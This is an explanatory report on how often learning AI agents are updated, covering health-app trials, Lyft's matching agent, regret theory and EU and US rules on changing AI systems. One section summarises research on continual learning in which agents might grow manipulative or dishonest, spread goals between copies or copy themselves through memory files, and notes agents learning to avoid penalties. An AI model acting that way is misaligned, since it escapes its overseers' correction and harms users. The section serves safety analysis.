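Investigators can replay an agent's decisions if it updates at fixed times and they keep complete records. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that the Oralytics and MiWaves teams recalculated the agent's settings after each update and checked that they matched the logs. In an earlier trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, the agent used estimates when recent step counts arrived late. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so nobody could reconstruct the data the agent had used to make its decisions.

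Replaying the procedure also helps investigators tell learning from chance. The Oralytics agent seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had already received several prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues then ran the same agent 500 times in a simulation where such prompts had no effect. The same pattern often appeared, so the original result was probably due to chance. In two other situations they highlight, the evidence of learning held up. A reviewer who saw only the agent's estimates could easily have mistaken the chance pattern for an improvement and approved it.

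The ban on changes during a trial has exceptions. The MiWaves team discovered during the trial that the agent was getting the time of day wrong, so they corrected the code, tested it, and gave it a new version number. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish such corrections to the program's logic from the updates the agent makes as it learns. They generally advise against manual changes, but without a way to make this one, an operator would have had to leave a known fault in place.

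The schedule means that patients' treatment continues when software fails and that the agent stays within limits set beforehand, but patients may have to wait longer for a correction. In LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, an app can send participants a reminder when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain why the agent updates only two and four months after each person joins. They expected two to four such visits a week, and each visit records only whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Two months therefore provide about 17 to 35 observations per person. Monthly updates might have kept pace with changes in people's behaviour, but they would have required too much computation.

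The team therefore chose the long interval because of data and money, not oversight. A person may have to put up with badly timed reminders for two months. Opening the app may also become a poor measure of success late in the trial, because someone who has learned to choose low-salt food no longer needs the app. The team accepted that the agent might then send too few reminders.

Investigators can also delay learning until they have some data on each patient. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 150 cardiac patients first wear an activity tracker for at least a week. They then receive activity suggestions at random, with probability 0.5, before the agent starts to personalise the suggestions for about half of the group.

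A badly timed reminder does little harm, so these trials provide limited evidence about agents that can do more harm. The investigators could also list every action in advance, usually just "send" and "don't send", which nobody can do for an agent that writes code or holds conversations.

### Goals that change after safety training

An agent might also learn to pursue different goals while in use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes this concern for agents built on language models. Developers currently do safety training before release and then keep the weights fixed. If an agent keeps learning from its work, that work amounts to further training on examples the developer did not choose.

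The post describes three ways in which goals might change:

- *Rewards at work*: people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people in sales may get better at manipulation. An agent that learns from success in such jobs might change in similar ways.
- *Reflection*: an agent that notices a conflict between honesty and helpfulness might settle it by ranking one above the other. It might also adopt a simpler, broader value that covers its old ones, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. With a lasting memory, its conclusion would carry over to later sessions.
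- *Spread between copies*: if many copies share a memory, one copy's goals could reach the others. An agent that wants long-term influence would have a motive to spread its goals, so such goals might spread more readily than harmless ones.

The case rests more on analogy and argument than on measurement. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series, describes the series as an attempt at conceptual work. The writers acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with their view that reflecting on goals would lead agents to revise them in this way. The closest measurements are of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made agents carry out more harmful requests, and Composer learned to avoid penalties. Both results fit the first pathway, but neither shows that an agent acquired a lasting new goal.

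The worry that existing safety methods don't suit agents that keep changing is better supported. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static model. According to the LessWrong post, evaluators testing an agent before release would also struggle to recreate months of its experience, because later memories depend on earlier ones.

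The danger depends largely on the kind of update. Updates are *bounded* if they can take the agent only a limited distance from the version that evaluators tested, and *unbounded* if it can drift arbitrarily far. They are *legible* if people can read what the agent has learned, for example in a text file, and *opaque* if they cannot, as changes to a neural network's weights usually are. Both distinctions are matters of degree. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque.

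A bound, like the drift bounds described earlier, makes approval last longer. Legible updates help people notice a change in goals before it affects behaviour, and let them delete a particular memory instead of restoring an entire old version. The Oralytics agent was largely both bounded and legible, since it had fixed limits on its probabilities and estimated the benefit of a prompt from only five numbers. Composer's updates change all the weights of a large model, and Jackson and colleagues mention no limit on how far the model may move in total.

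However, legible updates can make it easier for an agent to copy itself. If everything it has learned is in text files, it can copy those files and start another agent with the same personality and goals, without stealing any weights.

Learning after release could also make agents safer. People could read an agent's memories as well as its answers, and developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appeared, much as the Composer team did. The post also suggests repeating character training, which teaches a model stable values and manners, throughout deployment. It is unclear whether methods that let an agent learn new skills during deployment would work as well for correcting its values.

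The LessWrong writers think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the general public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, though competition from openly released models could change that. They find it plausible that companies will keep such agents mostly internal and release snapshots only as fast as they can test them thoroughly. The public would then get a fixed, reviewed version, while the company's staff worked with an agent that kept changing between releases. The number of public versions would not measure how well those staff could oversee the internal agent.

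## When keeping the policy fixed is less safe

A limit on policy changes blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the news site's readers change, its agent may start to do harm even though its policy is the same. Its test results also go out of date, because they describe its behavior under the test conditions. For example, passing a test with new brakes doesn't show that a delivery robot would pass with worn ones. The earlier arithmetic on test coverage therefore overestimates coverage when conditions drift, because it counts evidence as valid until the next policy change.

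### The case for agents that never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues' argument applies to agents that still receive a trustworthy reward but whose world is too complex for them to find, or even represent, the best policy. No policy such an agent can learn is best in every situation it will meet, so if it settles on one, it gives up reward it could have earned by continuing to adjust.

Different sources of drift call for different rates of policy change. When the people in charge revise their goals, they know the date, so one planned policy change may be enough. A robot arm's joints wear gradually, and its operator can measure the wear and schedule policy updates accordingly. Drift that the agent causes, as when its recommendations change what readers like, can continue for as long as the agent acts, and each policy update may cause more of it.

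New situations are the hardest to plan for. Behdin and colleagues include among these situations rare events with very large losses, which an agent may wrongly treat as impossible. Learning from reward can help an agent handle such an event better only after it has experienced one.

They illustrate gradual wear with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The agent applies torque to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there. Friction slows the rod in proportion to its speed, and the friction coefficient grows roughly with the square of time. One agent updates its policy throughout a run of 250,000 steps. The second agent copies the first agent's policy every 30,000 steps and keeps it fixed in between.

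Without rust, the copies did as well as the learning agent once it had found a good policy. With rust, they failed as the friction built up, because they had not learned to apply the larger torques it required. The learning agent stayed close to the best possible reward. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

The experiment shows that 30,000 steps was too long an interval for this rate of rusting, but it doesn't show that every schedule fails. The reward also measured everything that mattered about the pendulum, which rewards rarely do for agents that deal with people.

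*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) measured more broadly how much accuracy is lost by freezing a model, using 3,933 runs on simulated data and two sets of real records. The models were simple classifiers, and the correct answer was available immediately after each prediction. The table gives their average accuracy after drift began. The scheduled models could be retrained up to 5, 10 or 20 times per run.

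| Data | Never changed | Retrained on a schedule | Updated after every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network attacks | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Never changing the model was by far the worst choice, as in the earlier simulation of medical software whose proposed updates rose and fell in quality. On the network data, the frozen model did worse than a coin toss. But a few scheduled changes recovered most of the lost performance on both real datasets, and on the loan data they came within about one percentage point of constant updating.

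Immediate feedback favours constant updating in this test, but a real lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Dasari also added artificial drift to the real records, so the size of these losses is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary model becomes outdated.

### What Lyft's experiment compared

Lyft's matching agent is the best-documented case of constant updating in a large business. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. After each match, the agent adjusts it:

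$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the driver's current place and time $s$, $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is where and when the ride ends, $d$ is the ride's length, $\gamma$ discounts later earnings, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a $45 ride from Oakland ends where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the total is $245, which is $20 more than Oakland's estimate of $225. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Oakland's estimate rises by $2 to $227.

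Every few seconds, Lyft matches waiting riders with drivers to maximize the total gain in value. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, the agent's estimates of drivers' value rose well above the previous week's, then fell back within days. An agent still using the previous week's estimates would have undervalued drivers on one of the busiest nights of the year.

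Lyft could not test the agent on half of its users, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. Instead, it turned the agent on and off for a month in all its cities. It assigned blocks of hours at random and reversed the assignment the following week. With the agent on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

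The comparison was with Lyft's older matching method, which did not consider where a ride would leave the driver. The gains therefore combine the benefits of looking ahead and learning constantly. Earlier systems at other companies also looked ahead, but used estimates that stayed fixed for a week or so. Only a test against a system like that would show how much constant learning added. The Lyft case is strong evidence that an online learner can run a critical service, but it only weakly supports updating every few seconds rather than every week.

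In Lyft's tests, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch between the two methods. The agent's estimates change every few seconds, so nobody could have measured the effect of a single update, and the tests were evidence about the learning procedure instead.

That evidence is easier to accept because only the estimates change, while the rule that turns them into matches stays fixed. The team also decided against deep neural networks, which they considered too opaque for such a critical component. They could plot the learned values on a map of San Francisco and see that they made sense. At night, values were high only downtown, while on a weekday morning they were high across a much wider area.

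### Who decides when to update

Behdin and colleagues argue for letting an agent decide when to update its policy "without human intervention". Their argument is strongest for places people know little about, such as other planets.

Dasari's results give some reason to doubt that automatic triggers time retraining better than a plain schedule. Dasari tested a schedule and two triggers on models that stayed fixed between retrainings. One trigger retrained the model when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other when a statistical test, ADWIN, detected a change in the error rate. The table gives accuracy after drift began in the simulated data.

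| Timing | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Drift back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

The schedule was clearly better than the triggers for sudden and gradual drift. The threshold often reacted to noise and used up its budget before the real change. ADWIN often missed gradual drift entirely. The triggers did slightly better when conditions switched back and forth, though that difference could be due to chance.

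*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a better trigger for retraining. The method forecasts how well the current model and possible replacements will perform, then weighs the expected gain against the cost of retraining. It beat existing methods on seven datasets. Regol and colleagues also found that ordinary drift detectors recommend retraining far too often when it is expensive, because the detectors don't account for that cost.

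An agent that decides when to update its own policy bases that decision on its reward. If the reward is clicks and the policy offends readers without reducing clicks, nothing in the reward prompts the agent to change the policy. People can notice readers' complaints and intervene, but only if they have kept the ability to do so.

Behdin and colleagues recommend treating saved copies of the model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". They also advise operators to keep fallback policies in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. These recommendations conflict unless the operator keeps some identifiable versions to fall back on.

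### What theory says when rewards can change

The guarantees that an agent can learn with four policy changes in a million interactions assume that each option's average reward stays the same. In the *adversarial* version of the problem, an opponent may choose, before the run begins, the reward of every option at every moment. The agent sees only the reward of the option it picks, and its regret is still measured against the best single option.

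If changing options carries no penalty, regret over $T$ interactions grows as $\sqrt{T}$ even here. In *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved that if each change adds a penalty of one unit, the total of lost reward and penalties must grow as $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million interactions, that raises the total from about 1,000 to about 10,000, ignoring constants. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already proved a similar bound, but only for losses that can grow beyond a fixed range.

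Suppose the football story is always better than the election story by a small amount $\varepsilon$, but readers' interest in both rises and falls together. If the site shows only football and clicks drop, it can't tell whether football is the worse story or readers are clicking less on everything. In the proof, the agent learns about the difference only when it changes options. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ changes to find the better option, and loses about $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ interactions if it never finds it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million interactions, the agent needs about 10,000 changes to find the better option and loses about 10,000 in reward if it doesn't.

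The better option stays the same throughout this proof, so the extra regret comes from the switching penalties the agent incurs to gather information, not from having to track changes in which option is better. If the agent could see every option's reward at each step, its regret would grow only as $\sqrt{T}$, even with the switching penalties.

Dekel and colleagues penalize each change of action, even when the policy stays the same. A website, for example, can compare two stories by choosing between them at random under one fixed policy. The theorem applies better to a factory that has to reconfigure its production line to try each option.

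Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs*, extended the result to episodes with several steps. They charge for changes between policies that always take the same action in the same state. With $N$ policy changes over $T$ episodes, the lost reward is at least on the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{HSA}{N}}$$

where $H$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of steps, states and actions. For a million episodes, leaving out $HSA$, constants and logarithms:

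| Policy changes | Lost reward | Lost reward plus one unit per change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500,000 | 500,004 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Four policy changes are enough to keep the regret of a simple bandit agent near 1,250 when rewards follow a fixed pattern, but they guarantee almost nothing when rewards can change arbitrarily. The growing schedules described earlier change the policy often at first and less often over time, on the assumption that what the agent learns early stays true. Shi and colleagues instead space changes evenly, about $T^{1/3}$ episodes apart in a run of $T$ episodes, which is every 100 episodes in a run of a million. When the agent knows how its actions lead from one state to the next, the resulting regret matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

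Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate of growth for the bandit problem. It is lower than $T^{2/3}$ by a factor of $\log^{2/3} T$, which is between five and six for a million interactions. Earlier algorithms used one option throughout each block of time. Gan's algorithm switches options up to four times at random moments within a block and gives the most weight to observations just before and after a switch, when other conditions are most alike. Lyft, by contrast, had to discard the data around each switch because drivers needed time to move.

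These are worst-case results, and most real drift is milder. But they compare the agent only with the best *fixed* choice, and the best changing sequence of choices is a more demanding standard. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) cites a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KST}$ for this measure, where $K$ is the number of options and $S$ now counts the changes in the best sequence. With two options and 100 such changes in a million interactions, the unavoidable loss is around 14,000. Updating more often reduces the damage from drift but can't remove it. For example, the algorithm in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) restarts its learning more often as drift increases, and its regret bound still rises.

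### Faults and attacks that cannot wait

Suppose the news site updates the agent's policy every 90 days. On day 5, it discovers that the agent is promoting a fraudulent investment scheme and that ten readers a day are losing money. If the site waits for the next update, another 850 readers will lose money. If it tests a corrected policy for ten days and then releases it, that number falls to 100. If an editor blocks the story within an hour, there will probably be no more victims.

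Delay in fixing an agent is more dangerous when people attack it deliberately. An attacker who finds an input that makes a fixed agent misbehave can reuse and share it until somebody changes the agent. Constant learning might correct the flaw sooner, but it also lets attackers use fake accounts to teach the agent what they want. The need for urgent fixes is therefore a reason to be able to change the policy quickly, but not to let it learn all the time.

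A strict limit on changes can also leave an operator with none left when it needs one. With fast deployment, Dasari's error-threshold rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. A site allowed four releases a year could use them all on minor improvements by September, so it needs a separate allowance for urgent fixes.

Slow deployment has a similar effect. In Dasari's simulations, the old model stayed in service while its replacement was trained and deployed, and no other retraining could start in the meantime. When this took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, the system missed every other date and made about 10 changes instead of 20. With scheduled retraining, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under sudden or gradual drift, but by 4.9 points when conditions switched back and forth. A review board that takes slightly longer than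 the planned retraining interval to approve each change would cause the same problem.

### Rare updates that change a lot at once

Fewer releases usually mean larger ones. Suppose engineers make 12 changes in a quarter and release them together. If the new version has a fault, the cause may be any of the 12 changes or an interaction between any of the 66 pairs. If they release the changes one at a time, an interaction may still cause the fault, but the engineers know which change triggered it.

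The GPT-4o update had this problem. But separate releases help only if engineers leave enough time between them to see what each one does, as the Claude incidents described earlier show.

The size of a delayed update depends on how the best policy drifts. If the best policy moves 1% a day in the same direction, it will have moved 30% after 30 days. If each day's move is in a random direction, independent of the last, it will typically have moved only about $\sqrt{30}\%$, or 5.5%. Waiting therefore leads to much larger updates under steady drift, but avoids many needless changes when conditions mostly fluctuate.

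### A simple model of the update interval

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows why no single interval suits every agent. Let each policy change cost $c$, including review, deployment and the expected harm from a bad update. A new policy starts with no loss from staleness, and its daily loss then grows by $a$ every day. If the operator updates every $\tau$ days, the average daily cost is

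$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{a\tau}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

With $c = 200$ and $a = 1$, the best interval is 20 days. With $a = 100$, it is 2 days. (Ford Whitman Harris, an American production engineer, derived the same square-root formula in 1913 to work out how much stock a factory should order at a time.)

Updating half or twice as often as is best raises the total by only 25%, but larger errors in either direction raise it much more. Updating every 20 days when the best interval is 2 days, or every 2 days when it is 20, raises the total to about five times its minimum. Updating rarely is therefore not a safe default for an operator who doesn't know the rate of drift.

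Being able to undo a change quickly is a reason to update more often, because it reduces the expected harm from each change. Suppose review accounts for 50 of the 200 units per change and expected harm for the other 150. If faster rollback cuts that harm to 50, the total falls to 100 and the best interval between changes shortens from 20 days to 14.

The rate $a$ should reflect what the agent does for its users. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures staleness on the queries that users make, so drift in data that nobody asks about doesn't count. In a set of card-payment records that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 measurements had clearly shifted, but performance did not consistently fall.

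At the extremes, the model agrees with more detailed work. If changes cost nothing, it recommends updating constantly, and *RCCDA* (2025) likewise finds that updating at every step is best when resources are unlimited. Regol and colleagues show when an operator should never retrain. They prove that the best number of retrainings over $T$ periods is at most

$$T - \sqrt{\alpha / L}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and $L$ is the largest possible difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. Over 12 months, with $\alpha = 1.25$ and $L = 0.01$, the limit is 0.8, so even one retraining isn't worth its cost.

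The interval model leaves out two things that matter for safety. It applies the same penalty to every policy change, although large updates are harder to review. It also adds up average losses, so many small gains can hide a rare disaster.

### Combining slow approval with fast correction

Operators can make some changes faster than others. Lyft updated its estimates every few seconds but tested the new learning method for a month before adopting it everywhere. Other operators could let an agent adjust itself within human-approved limits and require a full review for anything outside them, such as a new kind of action, a new source of reward or a large cumulative change from the last audited version.

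Changes that restore or restrict behaviour can usually be made faster than changes that add new behaviour. Blocking one fraudulent story requires less evidence than deploying a new policy for choosing stories. But restrictions can also do harm, for example if a health app stops answering questions about overdoses.

Restoring an old version is not always safe either. In the rusting pendulum, a policy from the start of the run would fail if restored at the end. An operator that relies on a fallback policy has to keep testing it under current conditions and replace it when it no longer works. Rollback also doesn't help against an attack that works on the old version.

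Drift alarms are useful for deciding when people should look at an agent. Suppose conditions change suddenly once every 100 days on average, and each change adds a loss of 100 a day until the next update. This gives the same average rate of staleness as before, $a = 1$, so with $c = 200$ the best fixed schedule has an average loss of 20 a day. A perfect alarm that triggers an immediate update only when conditions change would reduce this to 2 a day. But if false alarms also trigger an update every ten days, the loss rises to 22 a day, which is worse than the schedule.

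If each alarm instead leads to a short review that costs 20 and catches the false ones, the total is only a little over 4 a day. The review has to be quick, because every day of delay after a real change costs another 100. Alarms can also miss gradual drift, so the operator should also keep a regular schedule. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with triggered retraining, but has not yet tested the combination.

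Operators have a reason to overuse any fast route for approving urgent changes. A company that is late with a feature may call it an urgent fix to avoid a long review. One remedy is to remove every urgent change that doesn't pass the ordinary tests within a set time, such as two weeks. Reviewers should also track how many urgent fixes each operator makes, since an operator that needs one every week is probably releasing policies it hasn't tested well enough.

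## How regulators treat systems that keep changing

The main rules on AI updates in the European Union and the United States determine which changes need a fresh assessment before release, but they don't limit the number of policy changes. A company may release a new version every month, or every five hours, without new approval if it described the changes in advance and stays within the limits it stated. These are called *predetermined changes*. Even one unplanned change can require a new review.

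### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places heavy duties on *high-risk* systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and many medical devices that use AI. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, robustness, documentation and human oversight.

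A *substantial modification* makes a system legally new, so the system needs another conformity assessment. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines the term as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a shop that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the shop the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. Under EU product guidance, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that a change did not affect.

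If applied strictly, this rule could make online learning impractical, because any update might affect accuracy. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes in systems that keep learning, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and the initial assessment covered them. *Recital 128* of the Act describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

Suppose the hiring tool retrains itself every month, and its assessed plan allows the selection rates of men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. If the gap grows from two points to four, the exception still applies, no matter how many times the tool has retrained. It stops applying if the gap reaches seven, even if each month's change was tiny.

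Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls *feedback loops*. This duty applies even when every change is predetermined. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it shortlisted gets no data on how the others would have done. If it wrongly rejects older applicants, its new data will contain few older workers whose records could correct the mistake. The provider could collect some of the missing data by shortlisting a few applicants at random, which is a form of exploration.

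As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed them after technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule. The Commission had proposed December 2, 2027 as the latest start date for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which fall in late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE.

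The regulation also affects which systems need an assessment. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but the new definition of that term excludes systems meant only for convenience, automation or better performance. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

### Updates that the Act leaves unclear

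Routine retraining is harder to classify than the shop's new uses. CERRE considers an HR department that regularly retrains its tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. The department might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. In either case, the classification depends on what the initial assessment covered and how much the change affects compliance.

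Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The Act requires the technical documentation to describe predetermined changes in detail, but it sets no numerical limit on how much performance may change. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

A predetermined change can also cause trouble in another system. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates the risk of an operation and another monitors the patient afterwards. The second program alerts nurses sooner for patients the first rated high-risk. An update to the first program makes it more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its assessed plan. But if the update moves a patient into a lower risk class, the second program will wait longer before alerting a nurse. The second program's provider tested it with the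 old ratings and may not know they have changed.

When a provider tests an update by giving it to some users and comparing it with the old version, the test could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions if they register a plan and get participants' informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, although their developers run such tests all the time.

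CERRE argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to its series on regulation, and all three would benefit from that reading. But CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Such a check would help against bio-creep, the gradual decline that separate approvals can miss. It would work best if the provider compared the current version directly with the one in the initial assessment.

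### From locked algorithms to change plans in US medicine

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Significant changes normally need a new application. In an April 2019 statement, the FDA said that the AI devices it had authorised so far generally used "locked" algorithms, which don't adapt with each use.

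The agency proposed an alternative the same month. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) explains that a manufacturer would submit a plan with its first application, listing the changes it expected to make and how it would make them. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices* notes that the list could even include changes related to the device's intended use.

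Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, but required devices to stay within their intended use. The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and replaced it with a new edition in August 2025. The guidance is final but not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the law.

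A *predetermined change control plan* has three parts:

- *Description of modifications*: the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, and the performance it expects from them.
- *Modification protocol*: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release the update and inform users.
- *Impact assessment*: the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

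If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how this works in each of the FDA's three main routes to market.

The 2024 edition recommends that a plan list only a limited number of specific changes. This limits the kinds of change rather than the number of releases, so retraining on new images of the same type counts as one change however often the manufacturer does it. The plan should also state the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or detected drift. A manufacturer could therefore include a doubling schedule like the one described earlier.

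The FDA will consider plans for software that updates automatically, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on what the software can change and discuss the plan with reviewers before applying. Manufacturers should also say whether every device will get the same update or whether updates will differ by hospital.

An example in the 2024 edition shows a change that a plan doesn't cover. A program monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. After one retraining, the manufacturer notices that the program can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

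A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer made it. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to change how its tests determine the correct answers. The FDA would require a new application even though the plan listed the change.

The testing protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. This limits bio-creep but, as with the robot described earlier, doesn't protect later gains. If both comparisons allow a drop of two percentage points, sensitivity could rise from 80% to 90% after authorisation and then fall to 78% over six updates that all pass.

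The law has a similar safeguard for new devices that are compared with older ones. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the new one has to be equivalent to the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, a competitor could compare its device with a later version that the FDA had never reviewed.

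According to RAPS (2024), an organisation for regulatory professionals, the final guidance added a section on version control. The plan has a version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. The manufacturer has to document each change to the device, and the label should describe the version now in use. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider how users will see which version produced a result, and whether there is a plan for rolling back an update. These records suit monthly releases, but the maker of a device that adapts after every patient would first have to decide what counts as a version.

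These rules cover only changes that the manufacturer makes. A device that never changes needs no new application, even if its patients change and its accuracy falls. Manufacturers still have to report adverse events, but the Congressional Research Service describes a continuing debate over whether the FDA needs more power to monitor AI devices after release. With about 1,450 AI devices authorised by June 2026, loss of accuracy in unchanged devices may matter at least as much as the control of updates.

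### One diagnostic agent under both sets of rules

Suppose an agent scores photographs of skin lesions from 0 to 100 and refers patients who score above a threshold to a specialist. The threshold is 50 at release. Each month, the agent may move it anywhere between 40 and 60 based on recent results, but only if tests show that sensitivity is within two percentage points of the original version's and specificity within five.

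In the United States, the manufacturer would put the range, the tests and the monthly timetable in its change plan, which the FDA would review once. The threshold could then change every month without a new application, as long as the manufacturer followed the plan and documented each change.

The fixed range matters more than the size of each step. If the plan instead let the threshold move up to two points a month with no outer limit, the threshold could move 24 points in a year. Every step would follow the plan, but the agent might end up referring very different patients.

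Under the AI Act, the monthly changes would fit the exception for learning systems if the initial assessment covered them. The result would probably be the same if engineers moved the threshold by hand, because a change can be a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it. The EU's medical device rules would also apply, and they have their own test for significant changes.

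In September, the manufacturer wants the agent to use a new input. The table compares this change with the monthly ones, assuming the plan and the EU assessment cover the same things.

| Change | FDA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moves to 54 and passes the tests | Release it and document it | No new assessment |
| Best threshold is 63 | New application likely | Exception no longer applies, so new assessment if compliance is affected |
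| Threshold moves to 44 but fails the tests | Record the failure and don't release it | Outside the assessed plan |
| Photographs from a new phone that meets the plan's camera specification | Release it after the planned tests | No new assessment |
| Images from a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention | New application | New assessment likely |

The two camera rows follow an example in the FDA guidance, where the plan can cover a new phone but not a thermal camera. A plan can also include some new types of input from the start, and the guidance mentions a patient's age as one. The manufacturer could therefore have avoided a later application if it had foreseen that change and described how to test it.

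The AI Act's treatment of the thermal camera is less certain than the FDA's. The agent's purpose would stay the same, so the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the camera affected compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness. The camera probably would affect compliance, because the provider has no earlier evidence of how well the agent interprets thermal images.

One new input can therefore need more review than a year of monthly updates. This is reasonable if the limits are tight and the tests are good, because reviewers have already examined what the monthly updates can do. But neither set of rules fully protects the rest of the hospital. If lowering the threshold to 40 doubles the number of referrals, patients may wait longer for a specialist, even though the agent has stayed within its plan.

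### Updates to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can write code, summarise records and answer medical questions, so its developer cannot easily list every use and test each change against all of them. The rules for the largest models focus instead on severe risks, such as help with building weapons. They also require developers to report on updated models.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers who sign it give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. California's law SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

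| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new report | A change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" model |
| When it is due | Before release, if the developer made the change deliberately | Before or at deployment |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | The public |
| Regular review | Every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Every year, for large developers' safety frameworks |

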